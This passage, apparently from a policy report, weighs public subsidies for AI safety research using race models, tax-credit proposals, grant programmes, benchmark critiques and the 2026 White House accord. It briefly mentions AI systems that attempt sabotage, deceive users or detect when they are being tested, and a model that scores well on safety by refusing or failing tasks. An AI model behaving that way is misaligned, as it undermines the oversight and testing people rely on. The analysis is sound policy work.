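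Gan then raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. Safety knowledge grows only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns to computing power. The companies respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, which rises from 50 to 75 per cent of the total and leaves none for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If a common rule also limited each company's capability research, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

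The companies keep racing because safety research does not change what they gain by arriving early. In Gan's model, a company accepts another month's delay only if the month lowers the total hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least:

*N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π*

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of what the companies stand to earn, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the chance of winning. With three companies, an *r* of 0.25 per cent, a *κ* of 7.5 per cent and a *π* of one half, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses a lead, and the companies together bear all the danger they create, so the threshold is only *r*, or 0.25 per cent. Neither threshold depends on the quality of safety research. Gan therefore expects the audits in the White House accord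 of September 2026, which sets no speed limit, to lower risk without slowing the race.

Public research might instead make each hour of safety work more productive. Gan models this separately:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old speed | Risk after companies adjust their speed |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 59.1% |
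| 2 times | 31.6% | 44.0% |

Faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. The companies speed up because better safety research has already removed much of the danger, so each extra month of waiting prevents less of it. On these figures, doubling the productivity of safety work would still be very valuable, but the remaining risk of 44 per cent is far above the 5.8 per cent that a common rule achieves without any better research.

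The common rule in that comparison is extreme, cutting capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power and extending the 18 months to 69. Gan chooses it to maximise the companies' joint profits, without counting what the public would lose by waiting or in a catastrophe. If a rule could delay the companies by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 per cent, slightly higher than with no rule and safety research twice as productive. So the advantage of a common rule depends heavily on how long governments could maintain it.

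A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all companies. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

The model also assumes that each company's safety effort is fixed, so it cannot show whether companies would respond to public money by cutting their own safety budgets, which would make a subsidy less effective, or by spending more. Gan sets the importance of winning at whatever level makes the companies devote half of their computing power to capability research, so the model does not independently explain why they race so fast. If the companies start with a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the gap in risk between racing and restraint shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

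### When better safety research makes restraint easier

In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed and keeps to it, whereas real companies watch each other and can change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can do so at any time, and find that faster safety research can help them hold back without a treaty.

In the model, safety research steadily raises the level of capability that two firms can safely reach. If either firm goes above this level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If both race, they develop as fast as they can. If both pace themselves, they advance only as fast as safety research allows, and a firm that is ahead waits for the other to catch up.

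Suppose the disaster rate is a constant *h* whenever the leading firm is above the safe level. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, *a* the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *b* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh find that lasting restraint is impossible if *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), and that all-out racing is no longer stable if *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *h* is 0.4, the results are:

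| Speed of safety research | Restraint possible if *h* is at least | Racing unstable if *h* is above | Result when *h* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of top speed | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 70% of top speed | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing or restraint |
| 90% of top speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | Restraint |

Faster safety research helps because a firm gives up less by waiting for it. If safe capability grows almost as fast as the firm could advance anyway, the firm gains little by exceeding what is safe.

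Reducing *h* has the opposite effect. Suppose safety research moves at 70 per cent of top speed and a new safeguard halves *h* from 0.4 to 0.2. That is below the 0.3 needed for restraint, so two firms that had been holding back and running no risk would start to race and take risks because of the safeguard. A subsidy may therefore do more good by making more powerful systems safe to build than by making unsafe systems somewhat less dangerous.

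If the danger instead starts at zero and grows steadily as firms move further above the safe level, even very fast safety research does not rule out a race, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still race too. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a new system for months before anyone notices, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Over a middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. This is a reason to subsidise both safeguards and tools that reveal how capable unreleased systems are.

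Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are only two firms and that both know exactly what the safe level is. Developers today do not know this, and may think they are below the safe level when they are above it.

More competitors usually make restraint harder. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 with three and 81 with four. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also favour speed more as their number grows. If every firm gets more resources, as a general subsidy would provide, the technology always arrives sooner. Whether the chance of catastrophe on arrival rises or falls depends on the number of firms, and the effect reverses once there are so many that each can expect racing to leave it worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves and a cautious publicly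 run developer can each help in some circumstances.

### Rewards, punishments and human players

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that whether rewards or punishments work better depends on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two developers race over many rounds. A reckless developer moves faster than a careful one but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whatever has worked best for others.

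If reckless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and have a chance *d* of disaster, developers as a group do better by being careful when 1.5 · (1 − *d*) is less than 1, that is, when *d* is above 33 per cent. But each developer also wants to beat its rival, so recklessness spreads when *d* is below about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, most developers become reckless even though everyone would do better if all were careful.

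Han and colleagues let careful developers give up some of their own speed to influence the others. These developers can punish a reckless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or reward a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. In the middle range, punishment usually reduces recklessness at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only if they slow the giver a lot but help the recipient much more. When *d* is below 33 per cent, however, strong punishment can stop developers from taking risks that are worth taking, whereas rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high.

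This supports subsidies as a cautious first step, but it applies less well to catastrophic risks because a disaster in the model hurts only the reckless developer. If it also hurt the public, being careful would be better for society even at much lower levels of risk, and over-regulation would be less of a worry. The reward also makes careful developers faster, so a government that copied it would be paying for capability.

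One of the model's creators later helped test a similar race on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked them to act as rival companies. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe, earn more and advance one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round after that. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but every Unsafe choice increased the chance that a winner would lose all their earnings. Players who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group.

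Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, which they had not planned, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often than players who were ahead. This analysis does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

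The researchers conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk, but their result is also fairly good news for safety technology. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything in the 90 per cent group, and a 30 per cent chance in the 60 per cent group. Most of the safety gain survived if a lower maximum risk did not make people choose Unsafe more often. Players seemed to choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. But players would have had to choose it six times as often to cancel out a fall in the maximum risk from 60 to 10 per cent.

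The experiment is only a rough guide to how AI companies would behave. The game was short, every pair faced the same competitive pressure, and a disaster harmed only the player who had taken the risk. A company that expects others to bear most of the harm has less reason to be careful than these players did.

### What the models agree on

In all these models, the desire to win gives developers a reason to take risks, and cheaper safety does not remove that reason. Developers can hold back more easily when they have fewer serious rivals, when they can see what their rivals are doing, or when a rule or penalty applies to all of them.

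The models differ on how much of the gain from cheaper safety survives. In the simplified race, the companies can lose all of it. In Gan's model, they keep about two-thirds to three-quarters. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research can lead racing developers to hold back, which would reduce risk by more than the research does directly. The differences come mostly from how easily developers can turn extra safety into extra performance, and whether they can respond to each other's restraint. Researchers could measure the first, for example by checking whether companies shorten their tests or release more powerful systems when a safeguard becomes cheaper.

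The models support clearer conclusions about how to subsidise developers. A general discount on computing power is the riskiest choice, because developers can use it to work faster. Funding for safety research is better, and funding that depends on how safe the finished system is should be better still, provided that somebody can measure its safety.

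## Which subsidies for AI safety have been proposed, and how would they avoid paying for capability?

Advocates have proposed tax credits for AI safety research, rewards for certified products, an international fund and a shared laboratory. Governments have so far mostly given grants to researchers outside the leading companies. Anyone who pays for AI safety has to decide what counts as safety and what proof to ask for.

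### Tax credits for research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most specific request to Congress. It proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for developers' spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a publicly available policy on managing its systems' risks. The tax authorities would run the scheme with advice from technical agencies, and it would expire after ten years.

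The group wanted the credit included in the 2025 budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the bill without it, but let companies immediately deduct the cost of all domestic research, including capability research.

The group's explanation leaves the size of the subsidy unclear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer that earns $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the American corporate rate of 21 per cent, this would save the developer $2.1 million, about 5 per cent of what it spent. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. Haykel adds that a company making a loss owes no tax, so it would need a credit that it could sell or claim in cash.

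The rule that a company must spend more than it did last year is also less effective than it seems. In Haykel's example the credit applies to the whole $40 million, so a developer that spent $39 million the year before would collect $10 million for adding $1 million. A company that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would collect $15 million every second year, while one that spent a steady $40 million would get nothing. Paying only for spending above an average of several earlier years would reduce both problems, but a fast-growing company's safety budget may rise every year anyway.

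The memo lists eight qualifying subjects, including data privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI. A company could earn the whole credit by improving features its customers already pay for, without doing anything about catastrophic risks.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader plan than a research credit alone. In a review of their 2025 draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes four parts that support each other. Developers would get credits or faster deductions for spending in categories that an official can verify, such as alignment research, testing against attacks and staff training. Buyers of certified systems would also get a credit. Developers that caused preventable harm would pay a tax surcharge and return their earlier tax benefits. The government would spend that money on independent research and better safety tests.

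Unlike the other parts, taking back the benefits, which tax lawyers call recapture, does not require officials to predict which systems will be safe, because they can wait to see which ones fail. But a developer that has received $50 million in credits can lose only $50 million this way, which is a weak deterrent if a failure could cost society billions. The developer also has a reason to hide its failures, so a government would need a way to find out about incidents without relying on the company's own reports.

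### Rewards for safe products and discoveries

A credit for buyers subsidises sales instead of research. Arbel suggests an "AI Safety Usage Credit" that might return 10 per cent of what a customer spends on a certified system. The certificate would cover properties that customers may not pay for otherwise, such as safeguards against deception by the system itself, and officials would update the requirements once or twice a year. If an uncertified system costs £100 and a certified one £108, the credit cuts the certified one to £97.20. This credit can offset a safety tax of up to about 11 per cent.

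Foreign developers could also qualify. Arbel compares this with American tax advantages for efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. However, the government would pay on every certified purchase, including those that customers would have made anyway. If customers spent £10 billion a year on certified systems, the credit would cost £1 billion. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, so developers would sell more of it and have more to invest in capability.

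Arbel would also give companies with a good safety record priority in government purchasing and quicker security clearances. He suggests requiring the owner of a patented safety method to license it to everyone at a modest fee, to encourage companies to share what they learn. A "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" would go to perhaps three organisations a year.

He cites two American precedents for honours of this kind. One is a national award for quality in business, whose benefits a study estimated at about 820 times its costs. The other is a workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average. Neither figure is much evidence of what a medal for AI safety would do, because the agency that manages the quality award commissioned the study, and the workplace scheme admits only sites that already have good safety records.

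A government could go further and promise to buy a safety technology that nobody has yet perfected, as donors did with the pneumococcal vaccine. It could, for example, offer £50 million for a monitor that catches 95 per cent of attempts at sabotage by an AI system, gives false alarms in no more than 1 per cent of harmless cases, and adds no more than 1 per cent to the cost of computation. As with vaccines, such an offer would work better for a monitor that already partly works than for a problem like aligning systems more capable than people, where nobody knows how to test for success.

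### An international fund or laboratory

Fox proposes that governments pay for alignment research through a Global Alignment Fund. Eleven countries that had created or promised AI safety institutes would each contribute 1 per cent of their public research budgets. Their economies produce about $60 trillion a year in total. If they spend 3 per cent of that on research and governments provide a fifth of the money, the contributions would total $3.6 billion a year. Countries without leading AI companies might join in return for access to advanced models.

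He doesn't specify whether the fund would run its own laboratory, give grants or pay for tax credits, so it is not yet clear what proof a recipient would have to provide. The plan also depends on governments paying into a common fund. Governments promised in Paris to double clean energy research and fell far short, and alignment research is at least as easy to free ride on.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a shared laboratory called the AI Safety Project. It would follow the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and have its own engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. The project would publish its safety findings, and members could share ownership of any other inventions with commercial value.

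Ho and colleagues identify two difficulties with a separate project for safety research. It might hire safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need them, though joint appointments could limit this. Companies would also be reluctant to let outsiders near models that are worth billions if copied. Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders can do some work without a copy, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions over the internet. People who study a model's internal workings need the model itself, but often not the newest one. Ho and colleagues do not claim that these measures are enough, and they leave open whether a separate project is the best way to pay for safety research.

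### What funders have paid for

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads the largest international grant programme. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced the programme that July as a fund of over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropic funds also contributed.

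Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits them to work on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. Successful applicants receive most of their money monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones, according to AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The evidence of their work is therefore a progress report that specialists can read, which is stronger evidence than a receipt but weaker than a safe product.

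In February the British government promised a second round for the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had closed applications to *The Alignment Project* and said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Alignment research takes years, and a researcher who leaves a secure job for a one-year grant needs some confidence that another will follow.

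Britain has other programmes too. The AI Security Institute has awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that depend on AI (AI Security Institute, *Strengthening AI Resilience*). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science, allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024. This programme aims to have AI systems show that their actions stay within agreed limits by supplying mathematical proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

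Funding elsewhere is of a similar size. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, of which up to $1 million went to the Alignment Project through the research organisation CIFAR. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing the risks of advanced models. In early 2025 the American foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months. In 2023 it had joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on safe machine learning.

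In March 2025 Fox estimated that worldwide spending on alignment was below $400 million a year. He added $100 million for government safety institutes to an estimate of $176 million for companies, universities and philanthropists, and left a generous margin for error. The $400 million figure is a rough upper bound and may no longer hold. Three hundred researchers who cost $1 million a year each, including their computing, would account for three-quarters of that amount.

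Investors put $131.5 billion of venture capital into AI start-ups in 2024, more than 300 times Fox's upper bound. Some of that money paid for offices and sales staff rather than capability research, but the total excludes what established technology companies spent on AI from their own revenue. Safety's share of AI spending would be very small even if Fox's estimate were far too low.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

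More money for safety research helps only if funders can distinguish it from capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the usual measures distinguish the two. It defines safetywashing as presenting capability progress as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. Then they ranked the models by this score and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

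| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
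| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Four of these safety tests correlate with capability at least as strongly as the capability tests correlate with each other, which is 67.5 per cent on average. A government that paid for better results on those four would mostly be paying for progress that developers want anyway. It would get more for its money by paying for better results on the last two tests, on which the more capable models of 2024 did worse.

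A seemingly small choice of measure can greatly change how closely a score tracks accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, while another is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent confidence. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy perfectly, but the Brier score, a common measure of error, is about 0.24 for the first and 0.05 for the second because it also counts accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

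A safety test could measure something other than capability and still correlate highly with it, because the companies that can afford the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a test is good.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how models ranked on 56 tests. Capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar orders, but safety tests with the same label often did not. For tests of refusals, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative. The tests may measure different parts of a broad concept, but a certificate for good "refusal" behaviour would still depend heavily on which test the certifier chose.

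*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the agent behaved unsafely. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe behaviour from unsafe to some extent. This is possible because the measure gives no direct credit for recognising harmless behaviour.

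Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models very differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first at not carrying out harmful tasks, with a score of 0.89, but it correctly recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records in R-Judge, the lowest share of any model. Its score on harmful tasks may be high partly because it was unable to finish them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that someone might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not design a weapon. A subsidy that did not adjust for this would reward developers for weak products, though too generous an adjustment would reward capability.

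Safety and capability can be separated to some degree, and a funder has a better chance of separating them if it pays for a particular behaviour instead of an overall safety score. Wang and colleagues found that models that avoided harmful tasks as agents also tended to refuse forbidden requests when users tried to trick them. The correlation was 72 per cent after adjusting for general knowledge, but the estimate comes from only 19 models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses considerably more than greater capability alone would predict. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that instructing an agent to be careful typically reduces unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 per cent.

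### What companies did with earlier research credits

Supporters of the tax plan rely heavily on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, an American law that encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases by offering a tax credit and seven years without direct competition for an approved drug. The credit originally covered half the cost of clinical trials, but Congress later cut it to a quarter. Companies had largely ignored these diseases, but regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for them. Arbel argues that the companies already had enough money and that the credit changed where they spent it. He hopes a safety credit would do the same in AI.

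The economist Wesley Yin, in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), found a lasting rise in new trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a limited response for the rarest. The tax credit may not explain all of this rise, because protection from competition was introduced at the same time. A tax credit reduces the cost of a project without creating customers for it. Protection against catastrophic AI failures has few paying customers, so a tax credit for it may also produce only a limited response, as with the rarest diseases.

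Companies also obtained the benefits for drugs that didn't need them. Kaiser Health News found in 2017 that more than 70 of the drugs approved for rare diseases had first gone on sale for common ones, including Humira for arthritis and Crestor for high cholesterol. This was legal because a company only had to show that its drug also treated a condition affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Products that were already very profitable passed even this fairly objective test, and nobody has an equally clear test for AI safety research.

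Companies that relabel other spending as research can waste a large part of a subsidy without making it useless. China cut the tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent for companies that spent more than a set share of their sales on research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), the economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimate that 24 per cent of the reported research was relabelled spending. The programme still increased real research, and they conclude that it would be worthwhile if other companies benefited even modestly from that research.

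AI companies would find relabelling easier in one respect, because they would only have to present one kind of research as another, whereas the Chinese companies had to present administrative costs as research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could legitimately count as either safety or capability research.

Ordinary research credits also reduce the effect of a safety credit. American law already gives a credit for work to improve a product's "function, performance, reliability, or quality", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape*. This credit probably covers much safety work, but it also covers capability research. OpenAI wants it to apply more readily to the computing power the company reserves in other companies' data centres, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes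 Perfect Sense* supports that request.

A developer's incentive to choose safety research over capability research depends on the difference between the credits for each. Suppose it gets back 10 per cent of any research spending and 25 per cent of safety spending. Safety research then has an advantage of 15 percentage points if the developer can claim only one credit for each expense, and 25 points if it can claim both. The same question arose in the drug industry in *United Therapeutics Corporation* (2023), a US Tax Court case in which a company had claimed both the research and the orphan drug credits, and some of its costs qualified for either.

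### Ways to keep the money on safety

Arbel accepts that the most serious objection to a research credit is the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially when such schemes could damage their reputations.

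This argument is convincing about large changes of plan, but a company can relabel research without changing its plans. A company with a research budget of $5 billion might describe 2 per cent of it, or $100 million, as safety work. A 25 per cent credit would save it $25 million, for perhaps $1 million in accountants' and lawyers' fees. Because tax returns are confidential, it would run little risk to its reputation. If the credit is too small to make relabelling worthwhile, it is probably also too small to change which research the company does.

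Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring companies to publish, which is a better defence. A developer that passed off valuable capability research as safety work would have to give it to its rivals. But the proposal lets companies hold back details for security reasons, and a government would struggle to tell a security reason from a commercial one. The rule could also backfire, because publishing the capability research would speed up everybody's work.

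Auditors can check that a company paid the researchers and computing bills it claimed for. Checking whether the work made anything safer is harder, and Narotzki doubts that tax authorities have the necessary expertise. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the earlier draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, would require detailed safety records from companies and have officials compare them with the industry's latest tests. This would make false claims riskier, but officials would still need to judge research that serves both safety and capability.

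Paying for certified results avoids the problem of classifying research, and in the models described earlier it works better than paying for safety research. It makes the quality of the test decisive, however. One way to avoid paying for capability is to reward only the improvement that greater capability would not have produced:

*s′ = s − (a + b · k)*

Here *s* is a model's safety score, *k* is its capability score, and *a* and *b* describe the usual relationship between the two. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 1, so a model that scores 50 on capability normally scores 60 on safety, and one that scores 70 on capability normally scores 80. A developer replaces a model that scored 50 on capability and 60 on safety with one that scores 70 and 84. The safety score has risen by 24 points, but 20 of those would be expected from the increase in capability, so the government pays for the other 4.

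This correction needs results from many comparable models. In Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation between general knowledge and recognising harmless behaviour was 85 per cent among the first nine models and 16 per cent among 20. A government that had set its payments after the first nine would have deducted a large amount for capability, which the fuller data did not support.

A developer may also train its system to pass the test. Arbel thinks prizes and public rankings avoid this problem because a company cannot keep faking the achievement needed to come first. The R-Judge result suggests this is too optimistic, since a model with no judgement can beat real competitors if the scoring is careless. Certifiers could use questions that companies have not seen, and check for excessive refusals as well as harmful answers. They would still have to deal with systems that can detect when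 they are being tested.

Funding researchers outside the AI companies prevents a developer from claiming its ordinary work as safety research. University teams also have too little computing power to build leading models, so a failed safety project is unlikely to turn into a rival product. Their findings may still help companies make their systems more capable, as training from human feedback did. Outside researchers also depend on companies for access to the models they study, and a team whose grant comes partly from those companies may hesitate to publish embarrassing results.

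### When the company already has the money

Leading developers can raise billions, so a lack of money rarely stops them from doing more safety research. OpenAI, for example, had computing power it could have given its safety team but preferred to use it for something else. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but according to Arbel the team received only 1 or 2 per cent. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

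Arbel thinks a credit could influence such decisions by making safety work slightly cheaper when a manager allocates the next group of engineers or chips. Suppose a computing cluster costs £100 million a year to run. The company expects to earn £300 million from using it for capability work, and values using it for safety work at £150 million. A 25 per cent credit raises the value of the safety work to £175 million, so the cluster stays on capability. The credit would change the decision only if the company valued the safety work at between £275 million and £300 million. It therefore helps most with safety projects that the company almost chose anyway, and it pays just as much for those that it had already chosen.

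A similar problem arises because few people are qualified to lead alignment research. Part of the credit may therefore go into higher salaries, as with other sudden increases in research funding. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, considers letting companies deduct an extra half of a safety researcher's salary from their taxable income. On a salary of $500,000, that would save $52,500 a year at the US corporate tax rate. The deduction would lower the cost of employing existing researchers without adding new ones. The post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits so far.

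Additionality is likely to be higher where money is scarce. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AI Security Institute). Any applicant can claim this, but it is more credible from a university group that cannot afford computers than from a company with billions to spend. The Alignment Project also offered up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, which let academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford.

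Public money can also pay for training new researchers and building and maintaining difficult safety tests. Companies underinvest in both because their rivals benefit too. Better tests would also make buyers' credits, prizes and purchase commitments more useful, since all three depend on somebody being able to recognise a safe system.

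## Does innovation policy replace rules and treaties or prepare the way for them?

Regulators could use the same test to keep an AI system off the market that officials use to decide whether it deserves a subsidy. Public money spent on safety may therefore make later rules easier to write and enforce, but it may also persuade voters and ministers that they don't need rules. Many advocates of subsidies assumed in 2025 that stricter measures were unachievable, but events in 2026 proved them only partly right.

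### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, assign a team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

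The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies can choose their own. The signed text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, leaves room for binding rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

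The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The government task force that met with them has a mandate to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, and it is not a regulator.

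The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents in the same month as the accord. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

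Some rules do bind companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any developer of general-purpose AI models that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois has its own law, SB 315.

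Neither the European law nor the Californian one limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for a slower pace, but their requests are not binding. Companies that agreed on a pace among themselves might also break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Governments and companies have agreed on testing and disclosure, but not on a limit. The accord followed a series of alarming safety failures, which probably did more to cause it than any fall in the cost of safety. Political obstacles that look permanent can weaken within weeks of an accident, and what governments do then depends partly on the tools and supporters they already have.

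### How subsidies can create supporters for rules

The political scientist Jonas Meckling and three co-authors argued in *Science* in 2015 that climate subsidies make stricter policy possible later. As the companies that lobby for a subsidy grow, they also come to favour rules that make their polluting competitors' products more expensive. Meckling and his co-authors found that most governments with a price on carbon had first introduced guaranteed prices or quotas for renewable power.

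California, for example, supported renewable energy for decades before it passed a law in 2006 to limit its emissions. Four years later, oil companies paid for a ballot measure, Proposition 23, to suspend that law until unemployment fell. Clean-technology investors helped fund the campaign against the measure, and about 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

However, the order of events does not prove that subsidies caused the later rules. A government whose voters care about the climate may plan both and start with subsidies because they are easier. The industry that the American subsidies of 2022 created could not protect even its own tax credits in 2025. It was less than three years old, while California's had been growing for much longer, so a subsidy may need to last a long time before it changes politics.

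It is harder to see who would play this part in AI. A solar manufacturer gains from a rule that hurts coal companies, but a stricter AI rule would usually restrain the same developers that receive tax credits for safety research. Independent auditors and makers of safety tests are more likely supporters, because a law requiring audits would bring them customers. If the six companies keep their December promises, each will soon be paying an auditor. But auditors who depend on those fees may prefer a law that requires audits without making them strict.

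Cheaper safety can also weaken opposition to a rule. Suppose a proposed law would require a test that costs a developer £50 million for each new model. The developer has a strong reason to lobby against it. If public research cuts the cost to £2 million, that reason is much weaker. Producers of CFCs likewise resisted a ban less once they had substitutes to sell. Cheaper tests would not weaken opposition to a limit on the speed of development, because they do not reduce what a developer loses by slowing down.

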